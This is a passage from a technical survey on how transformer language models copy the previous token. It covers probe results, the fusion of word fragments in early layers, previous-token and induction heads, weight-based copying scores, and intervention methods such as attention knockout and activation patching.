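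The typical test sequence never occurred in the probes' training data. This hardly matters for a plain copy, because a probe that has learned to read "pat" in other contexts can read it here too. But to read a merged code, the probe would need to have seen that particular word. Equal sequence counts for names and other text therefore don't rule out a training problem that affects only merged words. Accuracy could fall on unseen words even if the hidden state had lost no information.

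A related possibility is that the model stores earlier tokens in a different linear format at the ends of words. The proof that retraining cancels an invertible matrix assumes the same matrix at every position. If the model used one matrix at the ends of words and another elsewhere, a single probe might not work for both. The training data probably contained enough word endings for a probe to learn the second format. In the Wikipedia sample, ends of multi-token words made up almost a third of about 256,000 tokens for Llama-2-7b, and the proportion in the Pile is probably similar. Training probes only on word endings would directly test for a separate format, and holding out whole words would check for a merged code.

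None of these explanations accounts for the gradual decline on ordinary text. The decline may occur simply because a copy needs to stay readable only until the layers that need it have used it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, give some support for this in two-layer transformers. In their task the first tokens are random, so a record that the preceding token was "A" doesn't help predict the next one, but later positions need that record. When they blocked the training signal from later positions and gave the two halves of the sequence separate weights, a linear probe read the record much less well. Undoing either change made the record easier to read. Copies of the previous token thus seem to exist mainly for use at other positions. The idea that large models let these copies fade after use is a guess.

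### Evidence that early layers merge word fragments

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how Llama-2-7b merges tokens, using interventions instead of token probes. They split words that the tokenizer normally treats as one token, so that "table" became "ta" and "ble". They then measured the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last fragment and the hidden state for the intact word at layer 30 of 32 (counting from zero). The model rebuilds some words well and others badly. The last fragment of "po" + "or" reaches a similarity of 0.91 with "poor", but the last fragment of "err" + "or" reaches only 0.48 with "error".

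Those two words end in the same fragment, so the difference must come from the first fragment, and only attention can carry it to the second. Busigin and Pinter ran the model on the badly rebuilt word in each such pair, replaced one component's output at the second fragment with its output from the other word, and measured how far the final state moved towards that of the other word. Replacing the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than replacing any other single attention or MLP output.

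Next they used pairs that share the first fragment, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". For these pairs, replacing the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while replacing the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. The attention outputs were nearly the same for both words, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first fragments. A head that moves the first fragment through a fixed map would produce roughly this pattern. The MLP then combines the head's output with the current fragment.

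So the same layer appears to copy first and then merge nonlinearly. The effect is also much stronger within words. The attention replacement closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat".

The merged code is therefore a plausible explanation for the drop, but the timing doesn't quite fit. For words split in two, the hidden state after layer 2 was enough to close 80% of the gap, and for words split in six this took until layer 6. Feucht and colleagues place the loss of readability at around layer 10. The model may hold both the fragments and the merged word for several layers before the fragments become unreadable, in which case merging and "erasure" would be separate events. Busigin and Pinter didn't probe for the identity of the first fragment, so their results can't show whether this happens. They also used only words that the model knows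 as single tokens, whereas Feucht and colleagues tested words and names that the tokenizer normally splits.

### Do early layers mostly process nearby tokens?

If early layers mainly merge fragments, their hidden states should depend mostly on the last few tokens. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this without a probe. They ran a model on texts from the Pile, then ran it again on only the most recent tokens of each text. At each layer, they compared the final token's hidden states from the two runs. Because hidden states tend to share a large common component, the team subtracted the average hidden state before computing the cosine similarity.

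With five tokens kept, the similarity was much higher in the early layers than in the later ones. It fell fairly gradually from layer 0 to layer 10, roughly levelled off, and rose again in the final layer. Even in the early layers it was below 1, and keeping ten tokens usually didn't bring it close to 1. The team calls this a "soft specialisation", meaning that early layers mostly use nearby tokens but already take in something from further back. They suggest squaring a similarity to judge its size, so 0.9 means that the two states share about 81% of their content.

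High similarity would be trivial if the current token's embedding dominated the hidden state. To check this, the team also cut the text down to the start-of-text marker and the current token. The resulting hidden state was much less similar to the full-context state than the one from five tokens, even right after layer 0. Nearby tokens therefore contribute substantially to the hidden state after a single layer.

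This result is consistent with previous-token copying but doesn't establish it. A head that averaged the last five tokens, or carried over only their grammatical roles, would give the same result. The experiment measures how much the hidden state depends on the recent tokens as a group, and doesn't test whether a linear map can identify any of them.

The averages also don't show how much the similarity varied between kinds of token. With ten tokens kept, the similarity after layer 0 was extremely high for uncommon words and word fragments, lower for common words like "the" and "of", and lower still for punctuation. The team guesses that the model has to assemble a fragment into a word before it can do much else with it, while a comma can start collecting information from further back immediately. Part of the gap may come from the method. In some models, a full stop or newline near the start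 of a text draws a lot of attention and has an unusually large vector, and cutting the text can make an ordinary full stop behave this way.

*LLM-Microscope* reports that punctuation and other filler tokens carry a surprising amount of context, which fits the first explanation. Removing these tokens lowered performance on two benchmarks, even when they were irrelevant to the task. A previous-token probe scored over all positions therefore averages over tokens that probably hold quite different information. Reporting scores separately for punctuation, common words and word fragments would make the results easier to interpret.

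### A drop that later reverses

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that accuracy can fall without information being lost. They trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and several embedding models to identify the current token (offset 0). Each probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, adds a constant vector and compares the result with the model's table of token embeddings.

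Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest point around the middle, partly recovered, then fell again near the end. By contrast, Feucht and colleagues describe a steady decline on ordinary text in Llama-2-7b. The models, text and probes all differ, so it isn't clear why the results disagree.

In a left-to-right model, the later rise has a strong implication. The hidden state at position t is the only one at or before t that has received token t, since every earlier position was processed without it. When token t becomes readable again in a late layer, the information must have come from that same hidden state, apart from whatever the model could have guessed from context. It was therefore still there in the middle layers, in a form that the linear probe read poorly. (One of the embedding models uses attention in both directions, so the argument doesn't apply to it.)

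A similar recovery at offset −1 would be less informative, because a later head could attend to position t−1 and copy the previous token again. A researcher would have to stop later layers from attending to that position to show that the original copy had survived.

### Recovering whole inputs from hidden states

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last position. Their proof covers the layers where the previous-token probes fail. Their measurements also suggest that the hidden states of different prompts move further apart with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between the hidden states of two prompts rose from 0.001 in the first layer to 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. These are raw distances, so they would also grow if the vectors became longer.

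A more demanding test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B took the ten prompts whose hidden states were closest together and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. Among more than 343 billion pairs of continuations, no two had the same hidden state. Gemma3-1B's vocabulary allows 34 billion pairs per prompt, a tenth of that total, so the test seems to have compared only continuations of the same prompt. These differ only in their last token, so the test confirms that the current token leaves a trace in the hidden state but doesn't show whether earlier tokens do.

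Nikolaou and colleagues recover a text by searching for its tokens from left to right, which is far from reading a copy of it out of the hidden states. Because the search finds one token at a time, a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000 require at most 320,000 trials. In practice a gradient-guided search needs far fewer, and in a compressed version of Mistral-7B it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average. With only the last hidden state and no shortcut, a search would face 32,000¹⁰ possible prompts, or about 10⁴⁵. They leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

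Recovering a text from all of its hidden states doesn't require any copying between positions. If a model's attention layers did nothing, the hidden state at each position would still identify the token there, so the method would recover the whole text even though no hidden state contained information about the tokens at other positions.

The errors in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* bear a little more directly on copying. The study took GPT-2's last-layer states, optimised a vector at each position until the model reproduced the stored state, and then chose a nearby token. On ten-token prompts it recovered 66.9% of texts exactly, and 97.5% with twice as many steps and five times as many candidate tokens. Most failures involved common function words, which have many close neighbours in the embedding table.

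After one wrong token, the match with the stored hidden states got worse at every later position too. By the end of a text, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for correctly recovered texts. So the later hidden states depend on which token came earlier. But this dependence appears only when the whole model runs on a candidate text, so it doesn't show whether a later head could pick out the earlier token with a matrix.

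A nonlinear probe falls between a linear probe and a search through the model. If an MLP probe recovered the fragments of held-out names in the middle layers where a linear probe fails, deletion would no longer be a good explanation for the linear probe's failure. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) raises the same issue about the spelling of words. It treats early erasure as a possible complication for its linear probes and notes that a small MLP might recover more information than they do.

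### Whether newer models show the same pattern

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of these previous-token probes on a newer language model. Feucht and colleagues note that they tested only Llama models of about this size, English text and well-known names. Testing unfamiliar or invented names would be useful, because a model is very unlikely to have a stored representation for a name absent from its training data. If merging causes the drop, the drop should be smaller for those names.

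The most closely related newer studies probe for current or future tokens instead of earlier ones. Rizwan and colleagues probe only for the current token. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains linear probes on Pile text in three models to predict tokens the model has not yet generated. The probes' accuracy falls with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it is no better than guessing from word frequencies.

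There is better evidence that the merging step is general. Busigin and Pinter tested twelve models from eight families and found that in all of them, attention brings in the earlier fragment and MLPs combine it with the current one. The depth varied with how the model represents position. Models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, closed 80% of the gap within 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position took 5 to 10 layers. Busigin and Pinter suggest that these models must first compute which position is the previous one, but they haven't tested this. If the loss of readability follows merging, its depth should vary in the same way, so there is no reason to expect it at layer 10 in other models.

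## Finding the copying step in attention patterns and weights

Probe curves show the depth at which the previous token is readable, but not which head moved it there. To find the head, researchers check where each head attends and then what its weights add to the hidden state. Neither check involves training a probe, so a common word pair can't be mistaken for a copy.

### Scoring heads by where they attend

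The previous-token score of a head is the average attention it gives to the position just before the current one:

score = average of A(t, t−1) over many texts and all positions t from 2 onwards

Short texts inflate a head's average attention to the previous token. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each visible position a weight of 1/t, so it scores 0.21 on texts of 10 tokens and 0.006 on texts of 1,000. Computing the same average at other offsets shows whether the head attends more to the previous token than to others. A head that averages 0.30 at t−1 and 0.25 at t−2 attends to recent tokens in general, and its output will mix them.

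GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and in 69 of them the previous position gets more attention on average than any other offset. Few of these heads specialize in the previous position. In head 11 of layer 4 (L4H11, counting both from zero), the offset with the second-highest average gets 0.01 times as much attention as the previous position. This ratio is 0.18 for L5H6 and 0.33 for both L2H2 and L3H3, and the tenth-lowest ratio is 0.51.

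The scores have no natural cutoff, so which heads count as "previous-token heads" depends partly on the researcher. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) found so many candidates in GPT-2 Small that they kept the heads labelled in earlier work and added only those with scores in the top ten.

Random tokens are as useful here as they are for probes, because only a head that attends purely by position should score about the same on them as on English. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports results on both for a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The same head, L1H1, stands out in both, though it gives the previous token only around 60% of its attention.

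### How GPT-2 Small finds the previous position

GPT-2 Small has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions, which it adds to the token embedding at that position. A head could use these vectors to look up position t−1, but the model's main previous-token heads don't seem to depend on them for this. Averaging the position vectors in groups of ten gives ten neighbouring positions the same vector, yet the attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 hardly change.

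The model also gets information about position from the restriction that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Some heads in the first layers attend roughly evenly to all of these tokens. Their output depends on how much text came before, so later heads can use it to estimate each token's position.

L2H2 appears to use this information as follows:

1. Among nearby positions, it gives higher scores to later ones.
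2. The model blocks attention to every position after t, which leaves t itself as the latest candidate.
3. L2H2 lowers the score of position t, because it attends less to tokens whose embeddings match the current one. The highest remaining score is at t−1.

As an example with invented scores, suppose the scores rise by 1 per position, from 3 at t−2 to 4 at t−1 and 5 at t, and that matching the current token subtracts 3 from the score at t. The softmax then gives about 58% of the attention to t−1, 21% to t−2 and 8% to t. A head that works this way will always mix in some of the neighbouring tokens.

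L4H11 is much more precise, and it raises the score at t−1 directly instead of lowering the score at t. It seems to combine what the earlier, less precise heads have written. Blurring the accumulated position information in groups of ten just before layer 2 badly damages L2H2's pattern, but the same blurring just before layer 4 has little effect on L4H11. Stopping every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 does disrupt L4H11's pattern, so the head depends on earlier attention. It also works less well when the same token occurs twice in a row, which suggests that it partly recognises the previous position by its content.

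GPT-2 Small seems to copy the previous token at least twice, first roughly and then cleanly. This supports Busigin and Pinter's suggestion that models with learned position vectors merge word fragments later because they must first compute which position is the previous one. But the evidence comes from one model, and mostly from attention patterns on a few texts.

### What the head writes when it attends

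An attention head can give most of its attention to a position and still receive almost no information from it. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads sometimes attend to a default token when no token matches their query, and that the value vector at this default token is small. They therefore multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the source position.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, also include the output matrix. Their norm-based analysis measures the length of the whole vector that position j contributes:

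contribution of position j = ‖A(t, j) · OV · x(j)‖

This is closer to what a researcher needs, but a large contribution may carry little information about the attended token, because a head can write nearly the same long vector whichever token it attends to. For copying, it matters more how much the contribution varies from token to token.

Take a head that gives a weight of 0.6 to the previous token and 0.1 to each of four others. Assume that the transformed vectors OV · x(j) are independent and have the same variance, which we can set to 1. Variance grows with the square of the weight, so the previous token contributes 0.6² = 0.36 and the others contribute 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. The previous token's share is

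0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 90%

A head that spends 40% of its attention elsewhere can therefore write an output that is 90% previous token. The other 10% is linear mixing, and it is there before any later layer acts. Changing what the tokens contribute can move the share a long way in either direction:

| Attention weights | Variance of the transformed vectors | Previous token's share |
|---|---|---|
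| 0.6 on t−1, 0.1 on each of four others | All equal | 90% |
| 0.6 on t−1, 0.1 on each of four others | 36 times larger for one of the others | 48% |
| 0.2 on t−1, 0.8 on the start marker | Zero for the marker, which is always the same token | 100% |

The head in the last row would never count as a previous-token head if judged by its attention alone. Its output is weak, but all the variation in it comes from the previous token. The example assumes that the attention weights stay fixed and that neighbouring tokens are unrelated. Neighbouring tokens in English are correlated, so the shares no longer add up to the total.

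The MLP can change the mixture again by amplifying one part and suppressing another. Because the MLP is nonlinear, its output doesn't split into one piece per token, so Kobayashi and colleagues used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from zero to the actual input and assigns each token a share of the output. The shares add up to the full output.

In the first layer of GPT-2, the pairs that the MLP amplified most included "stud" + "ies" and "begin" + "ning". This agrees with the evidence that early MLPs merge word fragments. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that the residual connection and normalisation around the MLP partly cancel its effect, so measuring a contribution right after the MLP may overstate how much of it remains at the end of the layer.

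### The eigenvalue test for copying

Once a researcher knows where a head attends, the remaining question is whether its OV matrix preserves the token. The best-known test comes from Elhage and colleagues, who multiply the OV matrix by the embedding matrix E on one side and the unembedding matrix U on the other:

M = U · OV · E

M has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Ignoring normalisation and any later layers, the entry in row i and column j is how much full attention to token j raises the score of token i as the next token. If the head copies tokens to the output, the diagonal entries should be large and positive, because attending to a token raises that token's own score.

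Eigenvalues summarise this huge matrix. An eigenvector of M is a weighted combination of tokens that M returns unchanged except for a scaling factor, its eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue means that the combination promotes itself. It might represent plural words against singular ones, so that attending to a plural word makes other plural words more likely. A common way to turn the eigenvalues into one score is

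copying score = Σ λᵢ / Σ |λᵢ|

The score is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive, −1 if every eigenvalue is negative, and near 0 for a random matrix. The numerator equals the sum of the diagonal entries of M, so the score reflects how much attending to a token raises that token's own logit. The calculation takes little compute because a head of width 64 has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, which a researcher can get from a 64 × 64 matrix.

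In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads were clearly copying by this test, and their inspection of the largest entries in the matrices agreed. They don't treat the score as proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely to follow themselves. Here is a small example with two tokens:

| | Attend to token 1 | Attend to token 2 |
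|---|---|---|
| Change in the score of token 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Change in the score of token 2 | −2 | −1 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is 1, the maximum. But attending to token 2 lowers the score of token 2.

The opposite error, in which a head carries a token's identity perfectly but scores zero, matters more for previous-token heads. Suppose attending to token 1 promotes token 2, attending to token 2 promotes token 3, and so on through the vocabulary, with the last token promoting the first. Anyone who knows this rule can recover the attended token without error. But every diagonal entry of the matrix is zero, so the eigenvalues sum to zero and the score is zero.

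A previous-token head could also write into directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. M would then be zero everywhere, though in a real model some small overlap would remain and the score would depend on it. In "the United States of America", a head at "of" attends to "States", but "States" is a very poor prediction of the word after "of". Training should therefore discourage the head from promoting the word it copies, even if later heads use information about that word.

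The eigenvalue test detects heads that make the model more likely to output the token they attend to. Induction heads do this, so the test suits them. For a previous-token head, however, a low score is almost no evidence against copying.

### Testing the copy against the head that reads it

A fairer test replaces the unembedding with the weights of the later head that is supposed to read the copy. For an induction head, the relevant matrix is

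N = Eᵀ · QK₂ · OV₁ · E

where OV₁ belongs to the previous-token head and QK₂ is the product QᵀK of the induction head's query and key matrices. The entry in row i and column j shows how strongly a query from token i favours a position whose preceding token was j. If the two heads work together as an induction circuit, the diagonal should be large and positive, because a query from "Barack" should find positions that follow "Barack".

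Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of this matrix and of M for the induction heads in their two-layer model. Both sets were overwhelmingly positive for every induction head. They had chosen these heads because the heads' keys read strongly from the previous-token head, but that didn't make the result circular, since a strong connection could just as easily have produced negative eigenvalues.

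### A copy that the head scrambles as it writes

N can have a strong diagonal even if the previous-token head writes its copy in directions unrelated to the token's own embedding. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti et al., 2023) describes this arrangement in transformers trained on synthetic sequences in which some word pairs are common everywhere and others are specific to one sequence. In a step the paper calls remapping, the first-layer head attends to the previous token i and writes p(i) = OV · e(i), the same transformed embedding that the nearest-vector rule uses. If the value and output matrices are random, p(i) is nearly orthogonal to e(i). In 768 dimensions, their cosine would typically be within about 0.04 of zero.

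The remapped vectors still identify their tokens. For a random head of width 64, two different tokens end up with a cosine of roughly ±0.125 between them, while a token's vector has a cosine of exactly 1 with itself. The second layer can use this difference if it learns a query-key matrix of the form

QK₂ = Σᵢ e(i) p(i)ᵀ

If the embeddings are nearly orthogonal and all vectors have length 1, the score for a query from token A at a position that follows token B is

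e(A)ᵀ · QK₂ · p(B) ≈ p(A) · p(B)

This is 1 when A and B are the same token and close to zero otherwise. The second layer finds the right position without converting p(B) back into B's embedding.

Remapping keeps the signal for "preceded by A" separate from the vector for "the current token is A". Without remapping, the two would be hard to distinguish in the same residual stream. It also means the first-layer OV matrix needs no special structure, since the second layer can learn whatever matching rule that matrix requires.

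A probe trained on token embeddings may fail on the residual stream where a retrained probe succeeds. In the remapping account, this happens because the previous-token head applies a linear transformation as it writes the copy, so the copy never has the original format. The probe results therefore don't show that the model made a plain copy and transformed it in a later layer.

The nearest-vector rule can distinguish these cases. If the activations match the predicted vectors p(i) both at the head's output and in the residual stream some layers later, the head itself performed the transformation. If they match at the head's output but not later, a downstream component changed or obscured the copy.

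### Checking which later heads share the copy's subspace

In a large model there may be hundreds of later heads that could read the copy, and nobody wants to inspect a vocabulary-sized matrix for each. Researchers therefore use simpler measures of how strongly two heads connect. The composition score of Elhage and colleagues divides the size of a product of two weight matrices by the sizes of the matrices themselves:

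composition score = ‖QK₂ · OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ ‖OV₁‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In their two-layer model, only one first-layer head had a notable connection to later keys, and it was the previous-token head. (A software bug affected the original diagram of these scores, and they later published a corrected one.)

Yamagiwa and colleagues object that a few directions with large weights can dominate this score. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the size of the weights and compares only the subspaces. For a previous-token head and an induction head, these are the 64 dimensions the first can write to and the 64 dimensions from which the second computes its keys. The measure finds the best-aligned pair of directions, then the next best at right angles to the first, and so on, and adds up the squared cosines of the angles:

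projection kernel = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

The result is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. For random subspaces of GPT-2 Small's size, it averages 64²/768 ≈ 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. They advise against using this baseline as a significance test, because overlaps between real weight matrices have a different spread even when their average is close to random.

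In a two-layer model without MLPs, the projection kernel was large for only two pairs of heads, each made up of one of the top two previous-token heads and the top induction head. The composition score was large for only one of these pairs and noisier elsewhere. In GPT-2 Small, the projection kernel also connected L4H11 and L5H6, the two most specialised previous-token heads, to the keys of induction heads.

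The projection kernel's advantage over the composition score is smaller than these examples suggest. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by their output-to-key connection and measured how well the ranking picked out heads with a known role in a name-completion task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the projection kernel scored 0.451 in GPT-2 Small and the composition score 0.352. But in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a simpler version of the composition score did slightly better, at 0.379 against 0.369. All the models they tested have fewer than a billion parameters, and many newer models share key and value weights between heads, which complicates the method.

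A large overlap doesn't show that the first head copies the previous token, either. L4H7 in GPT-2 Small overlaps with the keys of many later heads, but it attends almost entirely to its own position, so it moves almost nothing between tokens. The projection kernel is also the same for a faithful copy and a scrambled one, because multiplying the head's value vectors by any invertible matrix before the output step changes what the head writes for each token but not the subspace it writes to. A retrained probe has the same limitation.

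### Using OV matrices to filter hidden states

Multiplying a hidden state by a head's OV matrix helps show what kind of information the head carries, which overlap scores don't reveal. The multiplication keeps whatever the head would pass on and discards the rest. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) built two such filters, or lenses, for Llama-2-7b, each by summing the OV matrices of 80 heads. The token lens uses heads that copy exact tokens from earlier in the text, and the concept lens uses heads that copy word meanings.

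One test of the lenses used analogies. If the hidden states encode the relation between a country and its capital consistently, Athens − Greece + China should land nearest to Beijing. With the concept lens, the nearest word was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the raw hidden states. The token lens did better on changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Summing the OV matrices of all the heads usually worked less well than summing only those of the heads chosen for either lens, so the improvement depends on choosing the right heads.

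Each lens has full rank, which isn't surprising because 80 heads of width 128 can together write to 10,240 dimensions, and the hidden state has only 4,096. But keeping only the 256 strongest dimensions did not hurt performance, so the information these heads copy seems to occupy a small part of the hidden state.

These results are for induction heads, so they don't directly test the first copying step, which previous-token heads perform. But the method would transfer easily to previous-token heads. Multiplying the hidden state at t−1 by such a head's OV matrix would show whether the head passes on the exact token, its meaning or only its grammatical role, a difference that attention patterns don't show.

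### Previous-token attention spread over several heads

The methods so far examine one head or a pair of heads at a time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives evidence that heads may be the wrong unit to study. The researchers split each weight matrix of their four-layer model into a sum of rank-one pieces. They trained the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them on any given text. Removing any combination of the others, even the most damaging one an adversary can find, should barely change the output. The method allows a piece to span several heads.

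In layer 1, the largest piece of the query matrix and the largest piece of the key matrix turned out to produce the previous-token attention together. The model needs each of them on more than 96% of tokens. This model uses rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Two pieces that are nearly always active therefore add an amount to the attention score that depends mainly on the distance between the tokens:

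contribution at distance τ = uᵀ R(τ) w

where u and w are the directions of the query and key pieces and R(τ) is the rotation for that distance. The contribution is largest at short distances, and not only in L1H1 but in other heads of the layer too.

Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. This is good evidence that the heads share one mechanism for finding recent positions, at least in this small model.

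To test whether the heads also copy the same information from those positions, the researchers compared the subspaces that the heads read from and write to, leaving out L1H4, which takes little part in the behavior. The subspaces were about as similar across heads as random ones, though sometimes slightly less similar for reading and slightly more similar for writing. The raw OV matrices were also mostly no more alike than expected by chance. The researchers call these effects very weak, but conclude that the heads largely write to different subspaces. They suggest that several heads may together carry more of the previous token's hidden state than one head could.

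In L1H1, the same query piece also interacts with a second key piece that responds to punctuation, line breaks and a few common words such as "the" and "and". This draws attention to the boundaries between phrases, at distances that differ from head to head. So part of the 40% of attention that L1H1 gives to other positions probably has a purpose, and the head's output will mix the previous token with information about sentence structure.

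If other models work this way, a probe on the most typical previous-token head would underestimate how much the layer copies. A probe on the summed output of the whole attention sublayer would cover all the heads, but it would also include everything else they write. A compromise is to sum only the outputs of heads with a high previous-token score and compare the probe's accuracy on that sum with its accuracy on each head alone. If the heads carry different parts of the previous token's hidden state, the sum should allow a better reconstruction than any single head, even where one head's output is enough to identify the token.

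## Testing by intervention whether the copy was made and is used

Overlapping weights show that one head could pass the previous token to a later head. To find out whether it does so on actual text, researchers change something inside the model while it runs and measure the effect. These four interventions answer different questions about copying:

| Intervention | Question it answers |
|---|---|
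| Stop position t from attending to t−1 in one layer, then re-run the probe | Did the previous token arrive in this layer? |
| Replace one head's output with its output on a text that differs only in the previous token | Does this head carry it? |
| Keep the copying head as it is and remove later sublayers one at a time | What changes the copy afterwards? |
| Remove the directions that the probe reads and measure the model's loss | Does the model use it? |

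### Blocking attention to the previous token

Setting an attention score to minus infinity makes the attention weight exactly zero. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced this intervention as attention knockout. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) applies it to every head in a layer. To test previous-token copying, the researcher sets the score between t and t−1 to minus infinity in one layer and records x(t) after that layer. The researcher then trains a new probe on the recorded vectors and compares its accuracy with that of a probe on the unblocked model.

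*Dissecting Recall* used the method to find where information about a subject, such as a person's name, reaches the last position of a prompt. It measured the change in the probability of the model's answer rather than a probe's accuracy, and blocked 9 neighbouring layers at once in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the test on English and non-English prompts and found that the information moved in layers 10 to 20 in both cases.

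Information can also reach the last position indirectly. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some information about the subject had already moved into the words between the subject and the last position, so blocking only the direct connection would not stop it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) blocks more than one layer to prevent similar leaks.

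Information about token t−1 can reach position t only through direct attention from t to t−1, because no position lies between them and the positions before t−1 never receive that token. Blocking this attention in every layer therefore removes all information about token t−1 from x(t), except what can be inferred from the other tokens. A probe trained on the blocked model comes close to the fair baseline described earlier, a predictor that sees every token except the one at t−1. At offset −2, information can also travel through t−1, so the researcher would have to block that route too.

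If two layers copy the same token, blocking one layer can still mislead, because the probe will succeed after the second layer whichever one the researcher blocks. Blocking every layer except one shows whether that layer is enough to copy the token. Blocking every layer after a certain depth shows whether an early copy survives.

The block also increases the attention weights on the other tokens, because the weights must still add up to 1. In the earlier example, the head has a weight of 0.6 on the previous token and 0.1 on each of four others. After the block, each of the four gets 0.25, which is 2.5 times its original weight. A frozen probe could fail because the previous token is missing from the head's output or because the other tokens contribute more to it, so it is safer to train a new probe.

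### Replacing one head's output

Activation patching avoids this side effect by taking a head's output from one text and inserting it into the model's run on another. To test whether a head carries the previous token, a researcher could do the following:

1. Run the model on a text containing "Don Francisco" and store the head's output at "Francisco".
2. Run the model on the same text with "San" in place of "Don", but insert the stored output at "Francisco".
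3. Check whether a frozen probe now predicts "Don", and whether the model's later predictions move towards those for the first text.

Everything else in the second run comes from the text with "San", so if the probe's output switches to "Don", the head must carry information about the previous token. A change in the model's predictions would also show that later layers use what the head wrote. The two texts need to have the same number of tokens and differ only in that token, or the head might be passing on some other difference.

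Setting the head's output to zero is a cruder test than patching. It removes the information copied from the previous token, but also the part of the output that is the same in every context. Later layers may depend on that part, which patching leaves in place.

### Following the copy through later sublayers

Suppose the nearest-vector rule identifies the previous token from a head's output but fails on the residual stream four layers later. To find out which sublayer is responsible, a researcher can replace the output of each later sublayer in turn with its average over many texts. If the rule works again when a particular MLP's output is replaced, that MLP had changed or obscured the copy. The copying head's output is the same in every run, because later sublayers can't affect earlier ones. But the researcher should also block attention to t−1 in later layers, so that the model can't make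 a second copy.

Removing a whole sublayer also removes everything else it contributes. A gentler method is to patch the copying head and follow the difference between the patched and unpatched runs. Let d be this difference in the residual stream at position t just before a later sublayer f. With the hidden states at other positions held fixed, the difference after the sublayer is

d′ = d + f(x + d) − f(x)

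If the sublayer's output doesn't depend on the copy, the last two terms cancel and d′ equals d. If the sublayer deletes the copy, they sum to −d. If it re-encodes the copy, as an MLP does when it merges two word fragments, they add a component in new directions and may leave d in place. The first difference, taken right after the head, reflects only the head's own linear map, so this method separates copying from later changes to the copy.

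### Removing the directions that the probe reads

To test whether the model uses the information that a probe reads, a researcher can delete the probe's directions from the residual stream and let the model continue. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, and μ is the average activation, the edited vector is

x′ = x − Q Qᵀ (x − μ)

The probe has to have limited rank because a classifier over 50,000 tokens normally uses all 768 directions of a 768-wide stream, and removing them all would leave only the average. With a probe of rank 64, the researcher removes 64 directions, measures the rise in the model's loss, and repeats this with many random sets of 64 directions. If the loss rises much more for the probe's directions, the model uses something in them.

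Removing the probe's 64 directions may raise the loss more than removing 64 random directions even if the model doesn't use the copy of the previous token. A random set of 64 directions contains on average 64/768, or about 8%, of the variance, while the probe's directions may contain far more, including part of the current token. A second control should therefore remove directions with the same total variance as the probe's. Measuring the loss only at t could also miss the effect of removing the copy, because the copy may be useful mainly to an induction head at a later position. Averaging the loss over all text could dilute the effect.

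Removing the probe's directions may also leave much of the copy behind. In the earlier example, the current token s varies along (1, 0) and the model writes the copy c along (1, 1), so the activation is (s + c, c) and the probe reads c from the second coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves s + c in the first. If s and c are independent and have equal variance, a new probe recovers half the variance of c. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead leaves (s/2, −s/2), which does not depend on c. So it is better to remove the directions that the head writes to, which the OV matrix gives, or at least to train another probe after the removal and check that it fails.

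### A subspace for the previous token in GPT-2 Small

A subspace can also be found without a probe. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) divided GPT-2 Small's residual stream into subspaces using only its activations, without labels. They then used patching to test what the subspaces do.

Their method relies on the fact that a position can have only one previous token. If one subspace holds the previous token and nothing else, all the positions that follow "under" should have similar activations there, whatever the current token is. If the subspace also holds part of the current token, the activations spread out over many combinations, and each one lies further from its nearest neighbour. Huang and Hahn therefore look for the division that brings nearest neighbours closest together:

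minimise (1/N) Σₙ Σₛ distance between activation n and its nearest neighbour within subspace s

An orthogonal matrix rotates the activations, and each subspace is a block of the rotated coordinates. Training adjusts the matrix, and the best version searches for neighbours among about 410,000 activations. The blocks start at 32 dimensions each, and the method merges two blocks if they still share a lot of information after some training.

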